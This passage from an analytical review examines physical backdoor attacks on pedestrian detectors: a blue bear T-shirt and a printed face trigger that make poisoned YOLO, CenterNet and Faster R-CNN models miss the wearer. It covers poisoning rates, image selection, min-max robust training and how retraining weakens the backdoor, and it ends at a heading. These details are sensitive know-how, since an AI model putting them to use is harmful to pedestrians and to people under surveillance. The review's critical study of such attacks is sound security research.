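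This clip has no score, but comparing it with clips 11 to 13 isolates the trigger better than any other comparison in the study. In those three clips, people walk up the same ramp facing the camera, and all three detectors missed the wearer in every frame. The place, the range of distances and the blue shirt are the same, and the light is similar. A backdoored detector could find someone at the dark bottom of the ramp when the bear was hidden, so the darkness there cannot explain why the wearer disappears in clips 11 to 13.

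Ma and colleagues also bought three blue T-shirts with different prints and filmed a short clip of each. The detector missed the wearer in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. The second shirt partly activated the backdoor. The researchers call such errors "occasional and minor", but 14.5% is about one frame in seven, and in a self-driving car those would be frames in which the system overlooked a pedestrian who knew nothing about the backdoor.

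They attribute the error to a gap in the training images. The poisoned images include people in black and yellow bear shirts with correct boxes. A detector that treated the bear alone as the trigger would fail to box these people, which would increase its training loss, so it has to use the colour too. The VOC photographs probably discourage it from using the colour alone, since they are likely to include people in plain blue clothes, also with boxes. But no training image was chosen to show a blue shirt with a different cartoon, so a detector that ignores anyone with a cartoon on a blue chest does as well in training as one that ignores only people with this particular bear on blue.

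Wenger's sunglasses backdoor also became unselective when the clean data contained no ordinary eyeglasses. Ma and colleagues expect that adding blue shirts with other prints would reduce the false activations. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

What the detectors learned about colour did extend to shirts that were not in their training data. In the test clips, they detected people wearing red and grey bear shirts. In a separate test, five students in the same positions took turns wearing the blue shirt while the others wore different colours. Each time, CenterNet missed the student in blue and detected the other four. The backdoor also worked when a student wore the shirt backwards, as long as the bear was visible. The paper illustrates these results with still images and gives no success rates for them.

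False activations may be more common when the wearer is far away. By the earlier calculation, a print 0.3 m wide covers only about nine pixels in the YOLO models' input at 10 m, and a detector probably could not tell a bear from another cartoon at that size. The tests with other prints do not show whether this happens, because Ma and colleagues do not give the distances in the three clips.

### Which frames were counted

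Leaving clip 14 out of the averages was reasonable because it never shows the complete trigger. Including it would have lowered the car-park average to about 75% for a detector with 100% in the other three clips.

The same problem arises in several clips that do have scores. In clip 1 the wearer turns about 150 degrees and back, and in clip 2 the wearer makes a full turn. In clip 5 the wearer stands still while the camera moves from behind them to the front. Ma and colleagues write that the wearer "is still identified correctly" when the bear is out of sight, naming clips 2 and 5 as examples. Yet they report scores of 100% for CenterNet in clip 2 and for both YOLOv3 and CenterNet in clip 5, which would mean that these detectors found the wearer in no counted frame.

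For clip 2, the statement could refer to YOLOv3, which found the wearer in 17% of frames. That explanation fails for clip 5, where no detector found the wearer in more than 0.24% of frames. The statement and the scores are compatible only if the researchers left out the frames that show the wearer's back. They don't say whether they did, and they define ASR as a share of "the total number of tested frames" without explaining how they chose those frames.

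The definition in *TransCAB* doesn't resolve this either. *TransCAB* counts frames in which "the trigger object is present", but it defines the trigger object as a person wearing the blue shirt, who is still present when seen from behind. Elsewhere it calls the bear on the front an important trigger feature, which would be a reason to exclude views of the back.

The published percentages allow a partial reconstruction of the frame counts, because each percentage must be a whole number of frames divided by the number counted. Clip 9 lasts 22 seconds and should contain about 1,320 frames. Its published rates all fit a count of 995, and no count near 1,320 fits them all, so about a quarter of the clip seems to be missing from the calculation. The rates for clips 1, 2 and 8 fit 466, 321 and 797 frames, compared with about 480, 360 and 840 filmed. The wearer turns in all four of these clips. The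 rates for most of the clips in which the wearer faces the camera fit the full length. The rates for the clips numbered 1, 2, 8 and 9 in *TransCAB* fit the same counts, so the group seems to have selected frames once and reused the selection.

The most likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues removed frames in which the bear was hidden. This is an inference from rounded percentages, and clip 5, which has the sharpest contradiction, is ambiguous because its rates fit either about 848 frames (the whole clip) or 424 (half of it). The researchers have released the dataset, so running a detector on the turned-away frames could settle the question.

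If they did exclude those frames, the ASR measures how often the backdoor works while the bear is visible. This is the right measure of whether a trigger survives distance, slant and shadow, but a poor measure of how long a person would stay hidden, because a real camera also records people from behind. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests adversarial clothing from every direction by filming people as they turn in circles and taking frames evenly from the video. A shirt with a print only on its chest could score little more than 50% on such a test, however well its backdoor worked from the front.

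### Evidence for each physical factor

Ma and colleagues claim "remarkable robustness" to movement, distance, angle, non-rigid deformation and lighting. The scores are high, but the evidence is much better for some of these factors than for others.

The evidence is strongest for distance. In three basketball-court clips, the wearer moved between 1 m and 10 m from the camera. YOLOv3 and CenterNet never drew a box around the wearer in any of the three, and YOLOv4 never drew one in one clip, so the backdoor worked at every distance in those cases. The detectors probably rely on the blue of the shirt and the rough layout of the print, since little other detail can remain at 10 m. The main uncertainty is how much time the wearer spent at the far end, because the paper lists only a range of distances for each clip.

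Dunnett and colleagues list missing checks on trigger size and placement among the main weaknesses of earlier detector studies. The T-shirt clips improve on this by covering a wide range of sizes, but the size never changes on its own. On the car-park ramp, for example, the light gets brighter as the wearer approaches. The perfect scores there show that the backdoor survived the hardest combination, a small print in poor light. Had the scores been lower, it would have been impossible to tell whether size or lighting was responsible.

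Ma and colleagues nevertheless rank the factors, but differently in different parts of the paper. They call distance and lighting the most critical in the introduction, but stress angle when discussing clip 14. When discussing the basketball court, they name angle and lighting and say that the attack can handle larger distances.

The table gives little support to the first ranking. YOLOv3's lowest score comes from an indoor clip at 1 to 2 m, and YOLOv4's from one at 1 m. The researchers blame poor indoor light, particularly in clip 2, but the table lists the light in all three indoor clips as normal. All three detectors also reached 100% in the poorly lit cafeteria and at the dark bottom of the car-park ramp. The improvement from the 50 extra images of dim and distant scenes is better evidence that distance and light matter.

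There is more evidence that angle matters. In the ten scored clips listed at zero degrees, 25 of the 30 results are exactly 100%, compared with 7 of 18 in the six clips that include other angles. The outdoor clips make the fairest comparison because they share a location, a range of distances and sunny weather. All six results are 100% in the two outdoor clips where the wearer faces the camera, while the nine results in the other three average 98.4%. Turning therefore seems to weaken the attack only very slightly as long as the print is in view. This comparison is still imperfect because the number of people differs between the clips.

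The hardest clip also differed between detectors. YOLOv3 did worst in clip 2, with the full turn, YOLOv4 in clip 3, with the wearer close to the camera, and CenterNet in clip 4, the backlit corridor. In each of these clips, at least one of the other two detectors scored 100%. Each detector seems to have learned a somewhat different version of the trigger, with its own weaknesses. If slant or backlight had destroyed the trigger's appearance, all three should have done badly in the same clip.

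The researchers sorted the clips into five lighting categories, from low light to bright sunshine, but did not measure the light with a meter. The ramp clips are good evidence that the backdoor can survive a change from dark to bright. In the only backlit clip, CenterNet dropped to 91.4% and YOLOv4 stayed at 100%, but one clip is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

The results have no column for non-rigid deformation. The shirt is cloth and must fold as people walk, so the perfect scores in the walking clips show that ordinary creases do not stop the backdoor. Larger folds are more likely when someone stands up or sits down, as happens in clip 3, where YOLOv4 got its lowest score, 87.4%. The wearer in that clip faces the camera throughout, at 1 m and in normal light, so none of the listed factors obviously explains the score.

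Folding is one possible explanation, and cropping is another. At 1 m, a camera held sideways with the field of view assumed earlier takes in only about 0.8 m of height, so part of the print could leave the frame as the wearer stands up. The print may also have looked larger than in most of the training images, and Liu and colleagues found that enlarging a trigger beyond its trained size weakened their backdoor. Without a record of folding or cropping in each frame, there is no way to tell from the clip which explanation is right.

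The videos show the shirt only in slow movement. The wearers walk, turn, stand up and sit down. Even on the basketball court, where some people in the background are playing, the person in the trigger shirt is walking. The paper gives no speeds, but at walking pace motion blur covers at most about a twelfth of the print's width, so the high scores are unsurprising.

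## The same T-shirt with other training images, detectors and retraining

The high scores in the nineteen videos come from one-stage detectors that were trained on all 552 poisoned images and not retrained afterwards. Ma and colleagues also ran the same footage through a detector trained on fewer images, a two-stage detector, and a detector retrained to recognise new objects. Because the shirt's folds, its distance from the camera and the light on it are identical in every comparison, any change in the attack success rate (ASR) must come from the model.

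The table gives ASR in percent, with two versions of each detector separated by a slash. It omits clip 14, where the bear never faces the camera.

| Clip | Scene | Distance | YOLOv3, without / with 50 extra images | Faster R-CNN, poisoned images only / training also controlled | CenterNet, before / after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indoors, turning | 1–2 m | 67.2 / 88.6 | 1.3 / 85.0 | 100 / 100 |
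| 2 | Indoors, full turn | 1–2 m | 75.1 / 82.9 | 10.6 / 84.4 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | Indoors, standing up | 1 m | 100 / 100 | 0 / 98.2 | 100 / 100 |
| 4 | Corridor, partly backlit | 0–5 m | 79.3 / 98.1 | 1.6 / 98.7 | 91.4 / 67.7 |
| 5 | Indoors, moving camera | 0–1 m | 100 / 100 | 3.8 / 97.4 | 100 / 100 |
| 6 | Outdoors | 0–7 m | 99.3 / 100 | 4.6 / 97.5 | 98.4 / 70.1 |
| 7 | Outdoors | 0–7 m | 100 / 100 | 3.0 / 95.4 | 100 / 72.7 |
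| 8 | Outdoors, turning | 0–7 m | 98.2 / 96.9 | 1.8 / 92.1 | 96.4 / 78.2 |
| 9 | Outdoors, turning | 0–7 m | 95.3 / 99.6 | 11.7 / 89.8 | 97.1 / 52.6 |
| 10 | Outdoors | 0–7 m | 77.1 / 100 | 5.7 / 100 | 100 / 80.7 |
| 11 | Car-park ramp | 0–8 m | 83.4 / 100 | 89.2 / 100 | 100 / 95.5 |
| 12 | Car-park ramp | 0–8 m | 99.7 / 100 | 80.8 / 100 | 100 / 68.2 |
| 13 | Car-park ramp | 0–8 m | 70.4 / 100 | 5.2 / 100 | 100 / 69.8 |
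| 15 | Basketball court | 1–10 m | 99.0 / 100 | 0.6 / 89.5 | 100 / 66.5 |
| 16 | Basketball court | 1–10 m | 72.1 / 100 | 3.4 / 83.1 | 100 / 71.0 |
| 17 | Basketball court | 1–10 m | 58.2 / 100 | 5.1 / 93.0 | 100 / 63.8 |
| Average | | | 85.9 / 97.9 | 14.3 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 78.5 |

### Fifty extra images

With the original 502 poisoned images, YOLOv3 averaged 85.88%. Adding 50 images taken in poor light and at long range raised the average to 97.88%. Clip 17, on the basketball court, improved the most, from 58.17% to 100%. That clip lasts nine seconds, so without the extra images the detector drew a box around the wearer for nearly four seconds in total.

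The extra images enlarged the poisoned set by only a tenth, so what they showed probably mattered more than how many there were. Ma and colleagues draw the same conclusion, noting that the seven clips with the largest gains were mostly filmed indoors or at long distances. Clip 1 fits this less well, because it gained 21 points with the wearer 1 to 2 m away in light that the paper lists as normal. The researchers didn't try adding 50 ordinary images instead, or retraining on the same 502 to see how much the results vary by chance. Gains of 17 to 42 points in seven clips are a lot to attribute to chance, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of light and distance.

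Without the extra images, the three basketball clips scored 99%, 72% and 58%, even though their listed distance, angle and brightness were the same. The three clips on the car-park ramp scored 83%, 99.7% and 70%. Something the researchers did not record must have affected how well the backdoor worked, perhaps how long the wearer stayed at the far end or how the shirt hung. With the extra images, all six clips scored 100%, so those scores do not show how close the backdoor had been to failing.

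The paper doesn't say whether the researchers chose the 50 images before or after seeing which clips failed. If they first saw the failures and then photographed similar conditions, the clips were no longer an independent test. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same study, discusses the images under the heading "Tuning Poisonous Data" and concludes that a few images can "compensate" for a low ASR in uncommon settings. This wording is consistent with choosing the images after seeing the failures, but doesn't establish it. If that is what happened, 85.88% is the better estimate of how well the backdoor would work in an unfamiliar place. The higher figure would still be realistic for an attacker who knew the target camera's surroundings and could prepare images to match.

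### Twenty images, chosen at random or by rule

The same group used far fewer poisoned images in *MACAB* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the *TransCAB* study mentioned earlier. They poisoned 20 of the 14,041 training images, or 0.14%, and disguised them so that a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. They tested the backdoor on 16 videos with 10,798 frames.

They drew ten random sets of 20 images and trained a YOLOv4 detector on each. They report results for one detector with a low ASR and one with a high ASR, which averaged 58.99% and 94.26% over the videos, although the shirt, the detector architecture and the number of images were the same. Clean accuracy was almost the same for all ten detectors, so a user could not have used it to tell which backdoors were reliable.

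Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the images in the two sets. The weaker set had more pictures in which the wearer's back was turned or the angle obscured the bear, and the researchers also judged that it covered their six filming scenarios less evenly. The point about the bear makes sense, because the detector can learn nothing about the bear from an unboxed person seen from behind, and a few such pictures are a large share of a set of only 20.

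The evidence about coverage is weaker. The low-scoring set took 8, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 0 images from the six scenarios, and the high-scoring set took 3, 5, 1, 7, 3 and 1. The high-scoring set is only slightly more even, with seven images from one scenario and one from each of two others. Its clearest advantage is that it includes one image from the scenario the low-scoring set missed.

The researchers also found both differences after seeing the scores. The other eight random sets could have provided a check, but the paper does not describe them. It does not report training twice on the same 20 images either, so some of the 35-point gap may come from randomness in training.

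They then chose three new sets by rule, taking mostly front-facing images and spreading them evenly over the scenarios. The table shows the ASR in percent for the first nine videos.

| Video | Selected set 1 | Selected set 2 | Selected set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 94.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 100 | 75.4 |
| 3 | 91.9 | 100 | 67.8 |
| 4 | 97.3 | 100 | 96.8 |
| 5 | 93.9 | 100 | 90.6 |
| 6 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 |
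| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| 9 | 67.8 | 99.6 | 72.5 |

Ma and colleagues describe the resulting ASR as reliable at around 90%. Set 1 averaged 89.95% over all 16 videos, but its results for individual videos ranged from 51.93% to 100%. The sets also did poorly on different videos. In video 3, for example, set 1 reached 91.9% and set 3 only 67.8%. Set 1 averaged 83.9% on these nine videos and 97.8% on the other seven, while set 2 averaged 99.0% on the nine. How well a person is hidden in a given place could therefore depend on which 20 images the attacker used.

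*MACAB* does not list the conditions for each video, but the matching frame counts noted earlier suggest that videos 1, 2, 8 and 9 are the same recordings as the same-numbered clips in the nineteen-video study. If so, the wearer turns in videos 1, 2 and 9, the three on which set 1 scored lowest. Set 3 also did poorly on them. A rule that favours front-facing images might leave a detector less prepared for slanted views, although set 2 handled the same videos well.

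The evidence for the rule is modest because it comes from only three selected sets, and random images at the same poisoning rate already averaged above 80%.

The choice of detector affected the ASR more than the choice of images. One set of 20 images gave an ASR of 95.19% on YOLOv4 and 36.08% on CenterNet, with both detectors taking inputs 512 pixels wide. At a higher poisoning rate of 0.2%, or about 28 images, CenterNet reached 74.20% with random images and 83.61% with selected ones. Images selected for CenterNet at that rate gave an ASR of 99.02% on YOLOv4. The difference within the YOLO family was small. One set gave 91.59% on YOLOv4 and 86.41% on YOLOv3.

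CenterNet had the highest scores of the three one-stage detectors in the indoor clips when it was trained on 552 poisoned images, so it can learn to respond to the shirt but seems to need more examples. This may be because the YOLO models started with parameters already trained for object detection, while CenterNet in the nineteen-video study started with a network trained only to classify images.

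### Faster R-CNN and region proposals

The two-stage detector Faster R-CNN hardly learned to ignore the wearer from poisoned images alone. At a poisoning rate of about 3%, its average ASR was 14.26%. Two car-park clips, with ASRs of 89.16% and 80.75%, account for about three quarters of that average, and the other 14 clips averaged 4.2%. Ma and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned Faster R-CNN misses the wearer. Qian and colleagues found clean miss rates of up to 5.0% with a different detector and different videos, so most of the 4.2% could be ordinary misses.

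The two high scores are hard to explain. Clip 13 was filmed on the same ramp, with the same listed light and distances, but its ASR was 5.21%. The detector may have partly learned the backdoor, so that small differences between the clips determined whether it activated. It may also have missed people in the dark at the bottom of the ramp, although it should then have missed them in clip 13 too. Running an unpoisoned Faster R-CNN on the three clips would help decide between these explanations.

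Ma and colleagues attribute the detector's resistance to the random sampling of background regions described earlier. The proposal step generally trains on only 256 regions of each image. An unboxed person in the trigger shirt counts as background, along with walls, floor and sky, so few of the sampled regions train the detector to ignore that person.

A different backdoor in *MACAB* supports this explanation. It was meant to make the detector label the wearer as a dining table, so the person kept a box in the poisoned images and only the class name was wrong. Training on boxed objects does not depend on a random choice of background. With 20 poisoned images, this backdoor had an ASR of about 93% on Faster R-CNN. The detector can evidently recognise the shirt across the test videos, so the camera's view of the print does not explain the detector's resistance to cloaking.

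YOLOv4 showed the opposite pattern. With 20 images, the dining-table backdoor had an average ASR of only 50.34%, ranging from 4% in one video to 100% in another. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the average rose to 98.33%. It can thus be easy to make a detector misclassify an object even when it is hard to make it miss the object entirely, so the ASR for one effect is a poor predictor of the ASR for the other.

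Faster R-CNN became vulnerable to cloaking when the researchers also controlled its training. They made the detector consistently learn to treat the wearer as background, and the average ASR rose from 14.26% to 94.00%. Every scored clip reached at least 83%, and both cafeteria clips reached 100%. Clean accuracy was 79.78, compared with 79.81 for an unpoisoned model. Since the footage was identical, the result shows that the original failure came from training. The researchers made two changes to training, however, and didn't establish whether both were necessary.

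The modified Faster R-CNN still averaged only 88.5% on the basketball court, where YOLOv3 and CenterNet had perfect scores. Faster R-CNN takes inputs 600 pixels wide, so by the earlier calculation the print at 10 m spans about 13 pixels, compared with nine for YOLOv3, but the extra detail did not make this backdoor more robust at long range.

Faster R-CNN was a much harder target than the one-stage detectors for someone who can only supply images, but the poisoning rate can exceed 3%. Ma and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested cloaking on Faster R-CNN with digital triggers, one at a rate of 5% and the other at up to 20%. In the re-test by Dunnett and colleagues described earlier, an existing attack made Faster R-CNN miss 44% of triggered objects. The T-shirt result therefore shows resistance under one set of conditions and does not prove that two-stage detectors are safe from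 poisoned data.

### Retraining a backdoored CenterNet

Users who download a detector often train it further for a new purpose, which is called transfer learning. Ma and colleagues simulated a user who, unaware of the backdoor, trains the backdoored CenterNet to recognise elephants and stop signs as well as the original 20 kinds of object. They combined the VOC photographs with 300 COCO images for each existing kind, 89 elephant images and 69 stop-sign images. They trained the model for 50 passes through this data with the reusable layers frozen, then for 50 more with no layers frozen.

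The average ASR fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, while accuracy on the original kinds of object remained almost unchanged. Nothing in the new data trained the detector to ignore the shirt, so the backdoor could fade without worsening performance on the training objective. ASR stayed at 100% in clips 1, 2, 3 and 5, in which the wearer is never more than 2 m away, but fell from an average of 98.6% to 71.4% in the other twelve, in which the distance reaches 5 to 10 m.

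This pattern suggests that retraining weakens a backdoor at long range first. At 10 m the print is only about 11 pixels wide in CenterNet's input, so the detector has little detail to distinguish the trigger from an ordinary blue shirt, and a small change in its parameters could be enough to make it draw a box around the wearer again. The new data may also have contributed directly, because COCO's everyday scenes include many small, distant people with boxes around them, and training on these could make the detector better at finding anyone far away, including the wearer. Angle is a less likely cause, because the wearer turns in clips 1 and 2 and the camera moves around the wearer in clip 5.

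But the two groups differ in more than distance. In the four close clips, all filmed indoors in normal light, the wearer sits, stands or turns. In the other twelve the wearer walks, and all but the corridor clip were filmed outdoors or on the car-park ramp. The corridor clip was filmed indoors with a maximum distance of 5 m, and its ASR fell to 67.65%, which favours distance over outdoor light as the cause. However, the clip has backlight and a walking wearer, so either could also explain the drop.

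In the ramp clips, the listed distance alone does not predict how much the ASR drops. Clip 11 kept an ASR of 95.45%, while clips 12 and 13 fell to 68.21% and 69.82% over the same range. The wearer approaches the camera in all three, so each score mixes distant frames with close ones. Sorting the frames where the attack failed by the height of the wearer's annotated box would show whether it failed mainly when the wearer was small in the picture, but the paper gives only one total per clip.

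If distance is the cause, the retrained detector would detect a wearer who is far away but stop detecting them as they came closer. A surveillance system might then record the wearer's approach before the cloaking took effect, while a self-driving car could lose track of the pedestrian at the range where braking matters most. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma and colleagues expect that retraining for more than 100 passes would reduce the ASR further, but they did not test this.

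## A printed T-shirt tested in pasted images, 3D renders and nine videos

Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on photographs of people wearing the actual shirt. Qian and colleagues instead pasted a picture of a human face onto people in existing images and trained a YOLOv5 detector to draw no box around those people. They then put the face on a computer-modelled shirt in rendered scenes, and printed it on a real T-shirt only for the final test, which used recorded video. The results show how much less successful the backdoor becomes between the pasted images and the video.

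Qian and colleagues trained the detector on COCO's 118,287 photographs, with an input size of 640 by 640 pixels. They assume an attacker who controls both the data and the training procedure, then offers the finished detector for download. This is more control than Ma and colleagues needed for their one-stage detectors.

### Triggers scaled to the person

When someone walks away from a camera, the person and the print on their shirt shrink in the image by the same factor. Qian and colleagues therefore set the width and height of the pasted face in proportion to those of each person's bounding box. Because COCO contains people at many distances, this rule produces triggers of many sizes, each matched to the size of the person in the image. It doesn't produce a similar variety of angles, because the pasted face is always flat.

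At a poisoning rate of 10%, the detector trained on scaled triggers had an ASR of 85.86% on pasted test images. The best detector trained with a fixed-size trigger, a face 20 pixels wide, reached only 50.42%, and ASR fell to 31.15% with a face 120 pixels wide. Qian and colleagues do not explain why larger triggers did worse. One likely reason is that 120 pixels is almost a fifth of the width of the detector's input, so the face would have completely covered many of the smaller people in COCO and part of their surroundings.

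The test images probably carried scaled triggers for all of these detectors, as in the study's main comparison. If so, the detector trained on scaled triggers was tested with the same scaling rule, while the others were tested on sizes they had not been trained on. That is a fair imitation of changing distance, and the gap agrees with the sharp losses Liu and colleagues measured when they resized a trigger after training.

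The result did not depend on a very high poisoning rate. ASR was 57.53% at a rate of 1%, 78.25% at 2% and 84.99% at 5%, then rose only to 89.97% at 50%. But the formula printed in the paper counts every labelled person, poisoned or not, so it is unclear what the poisoning rates are percentages of. Replacing the part of YOLOv5 that extracts visual features with any of four alternatives changed ASR by less than two points.

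Qian and colleagues also report an ASR of only 20.35% for BadDet, a 2022 attack by Chan and colleagues, and attribute the low score to its fixed-size triggers. But Dunnett and colleagues describe BadDet as scaling its triggers with the object. If that description is correct, fixed trigger size cannot explain the low score, and the cause may be how Qian and colleagues reimplemented the method. The experiment with six fixed sizes is better evidence for scaling because it does not depend on how BadDet sizes its triggers.

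### Training on worst-case disturbances

Scaling covers only one way a trigger can change. To cover other changes, Xue and colleagues applied random transformations to faces, and *CIS-BA* describes earlier detector attacks as exhaustively simulating the states a trigger might take. Qian and colleagues argue that nobody can simulate every physical disturbance, so training should concentrate on the ones that hide the trigger best.

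This makes training a contest between two steps, known as a min-max problem. The first step searches for the change to the trigger's pixels that does most to make the detector find the person again. The second adjusts the detector so that the person disappears despite that change. In the notation used earlier, with the clean images left out,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta^*),\,y'\big), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\Big[D_\theta(x',\,x'+\delta) - L\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

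$\delta$ is the change to the trigger, $y'$ is the attacker's label, which omits the person, and $y$ is the correct label. $D_\theta$ measures how much the change alters the detector's internal features. A large $D_\theta$ means that the detector no longer recognizes the trigger, and a small loss on $y$ means that it again draws a box around the person.

The disturbance $\delta$ changes pixels directly and doesn't simulate lighting, creases or a turning body, so training against it is not guaranteed to help with real light or cloth. The formula also sets no limit on $\delta$. A large enough change would erase the trigger, and the second step would then train the detector to ignore people with no visible trigger.

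Box confidences suggest that this did not happen. On clean images, 0.16% of the robust detector's candidate "person" boxes had a confidence above 0.5, compared with 0.14% for an unpoisoned YOLOv5. They also show how disturbances defeat an ordinary backdoor. On undisturbed triggered images, the share of confident boxes was 0.02% for a backdoored detector without worst-case training and 0.11% for the unpoisoned one. When Qian and colleagues added physical noise, the backdoored detector's share rose to 0.09%, close to the unpoisoned detector's 0.10%. The share for the detector with worst-case training rose only from 0.03% to 0.04%.

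It is not clear which part of the method is responsible. Qian and colleagues removed each term of the first step in turn and compared the results with the complete version, but their figures for the complete version are all identical to those they report elsewhere for the detector with scaled triggers alone. At least one of the two rows must be mislabelled or copied, so the comparison cannot show what the terms contribute.

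### Noise, blur, rain and colour in pasted images

The table gives ASR in percent on pasted images with four kinds of simulated disturbance. Both detectors were trained on scaled triggers, and the robust one also had worst-case training. Without disturbance, the ASRs in this series were 83.07 and 81.03.

| Disturbance | Setting | Scaled triggers only | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (variance) | 0.1 | 83.78 | 85.53 |
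| | 0.3 | 58.70 | 82.14 |
| | 0.4 | 48.07 | 66.75 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 78.55 | 82.69 |
| | 20 | 76.28 | 81.46 |
| | 50 | 21.19 | 34.06 |
| | 75 | 10.38 | 15.37 |
| Rain (number of drops) | 50 | 74.08 | 78.74 |
| | 250 | 69.38 | 76.25 |
| Colour saturation (multiple of original) | 0.2 | 25.37 | 45.08 |
| | 0.8 | 55.41 | 67.81 |
| | 1.2 | 15.98 | 37.95 |

Worst-case training helped most against changes in colour saturation, raising ASR by about 21 points on average over the five settings tested. It also raised ASR by 23 points at a noise variance of 0.3, but it helped less against heavy blur. Between blur settings 20 and 50, the robust detector's ASR fell by more than half, and at 75 the backdoor rarely worked. Qian and colleagues attribute this to corruption of the trigger's features, and training cannot make a detector recognise detail that is no longer in the image.

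They do not give a unit for the blur settings. If the numbers are lengths in pixels, a setting of 50 smears the trigger across 8% of the picture's width, far more than a person walking across the view at a moderate distance would cause. They may also have blurred only the trigger, because the unpoisoned detector's accuracy on people rose from 60.5 to 68.7 over the same range of settings, and blurring whole images should have lowered it. Real motion blurs the wearer too, which could make the person harder to detect with or without a backdoor.

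Qian and colleagues label the saturation results "light", but lowering saturation weakens a photograph's colours without darkening it. The results do suggest that the backdoor relied on the face's colours, because cutting saturation by a fifth lowered the ASR of the detector without worst-case training from 83% to 55%.

The result at 1.2 is odd because a 20% increase in saturation barely alters most photographs, yet it reduced the unpoisoned detector's mAP from about 53 to 40, a bigger loss than cutting saturation to a fifth of its original level caused. The software may have changed more than colour strength, perhaps by pushing many pixels to their maximum value. Ordinary detection suffered as well, so this setting is not a clean test of the trigger.

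### One factor at a time in rendered scenes

The table gives the percentage of rendered images in which each detector missed the wearer. The light settings are the rendering software's own intensity values and do not correspond to measured illumination.

| Factor | Setting | Unpoisoned | Baseline backdoor | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 m | 0 | 91.7 | 100 |
| | 7 m | 0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
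| | 12 m | 8.3 | 12.5 | 79.2 |
| Angle | 0° | 0 | 91.7 | 100 |
| | 30° | 0 | 20.8 | 75.0 |
| | 60° | 0 | 4.2 | 29.2 |
| Indoor light | 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 87.5 |
| | 10 | 0 | 79.2 | 95.8 |
| | 100 | 0 | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| Outdoor light | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | 100 | 0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| | 150 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Every percentage is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, so each cell probably represents 24 images, though Qian and colleagues do not state the number. If so, the robust detector's results at 7 m and 12 m differ by one image, and the 79% at 12 m is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 91%. The larger differences, such as the drop from 100% at 0° to 29% at 60°, are far too big to be chance.

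Angle weakened the trigger much more than distance did. Pixel counts alone do not explain the difference, although Qian and colleagues attribute both losses to the pixels that the trigger loses. At 7 m, the robust detector still missed the wearer in 83% of images, even though the print had only about a twelfth of the image area it had at 2 m. It missed the wearer in only 29% when the print was turned by 60 degrees, which halves the image area of a flat print. The rotated images were probably taken at 2 m, since all three detectors have the same scores at 0° as at 2 m. With the camera assumed earlier, the print would then be about 34 pixels wide in the detector's input at 60 degrees, compared with about 20 at 7 m.

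A better explanation is that the detector was trained on the face at many sizes but never on a body turned away from the camera. Scaling and pixel noise don't reproduce how part of the face wraps around the side of the chest when the person turns. Liu and colleagues later tried to address this by photographing their mug from several sides and pasting the views at random sizes and positions. They poisoned 70% of the training images for their disappearance attacks, so their results are not directly comparable with those at 10%.

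In both light series, too much light weakened the trigger more than too little. Indoors, the robust detector missed the wearer in 87.5% of the darkest images and 58.3% of the brightest. Outdoors, the attack's score fell steadily as the light increased. Overexposure can erase the trigger's pattern, whereas a rendered dark scene may keep it at low contrast without the sensor noise of a real camera. The attack's success in the dark could therefore be partly due to the rendering. Qian and colleagues also rendered rain and found that 150 or more drops per square metre partly hid the wearer, but they give no success rates for it.

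The baseline's scores fall much more steeply, but it is unclear what the baseline is. Qian and colleagues introduce BadDet as their comparison for ASR, then replace it with their own scaled-trigger detector for the noise and blur tests, and don't say which they used in the renders and videos. It was probably their own detector, because BadDet worked on 20% of pasted images and is unlikely to have worked on 92% of renders at 2 m.

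If the baseline did train on scaled triggers, then scaling alone did not make the backdoor robust to distance in the renders, where the baseline dropped to 17% at 7 m. Worst-case training would then explain the robust detector's range. If the baseline was BadDet, the results do not show how much scaling and worst-case training each contributed.

### Nine videos of the real shirt

For the last test, Qian and colleagues printed the face on a T-shirt and used a Xiaomi Mi 11 phone to film someone wearing it in a corridor and on a rooftop. The table gives the percentage of misses in each video.

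| Video | Scene | Unpoisoned | Baseline backdoor | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor, sunny | 5.02 | 17.63 | 67.65 |
| 2 | Corridor, sunny | 1.35 | 21.84 | 69.01 |
| 3 | Corridor, sunny | 2.68 | 6.96 | 40.87 |
| 4 | Rooftop, sunny | 3.70 | 5.25 | 62.56 |
| 5 | Rooftop, sunny | 2.56 | 3.47 | 61.42 |
| 6 | Rooftop, sunny | 0.59 | 4.86 | 35.94 |
| 7 | Rooftop, rainy | 2.58 | 5.02 | 61.42 |
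| 8 | Rooftop, rainy | 0.63 | 4.41 | 78.10 |
| 9 | Rooftop, rainy | 1.27 | 6.11 | 66.88 |
| Average | | 2.3 | 8.4 | 60.4 |

Ordinary misses account for very little of the robust detector's 60% but a larger share of the baseline's 8%. On the rooftop, the baseline averaged under 5%, compared with just under 2% for a detector with no backdoor, so it would still have detected someone relying on the backdoor nearly all the time.

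The robust detector averaged 59% in the corridor, 53% on the sunny rooftop and 69% in the rain. Three clips per setting are too few to show that the weather affected the scores, because the sunny rooftop clips alone range from 36% to 63%. The order does fit the renders, where bright light hurt the backdoor most. Videos 5 and 7 have the same score, 61.42%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

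Qian and colleagues write that the backdoor worked better at short distances and narrow angles. They illustrate this with sample frames but publish only one score per clip, with no distances, angles, clip lengths or frame counts. Readers can't tell from the table why videos 3 and 6 scored so much lower than the other clips from the same places.

### Why the real shirt did worse

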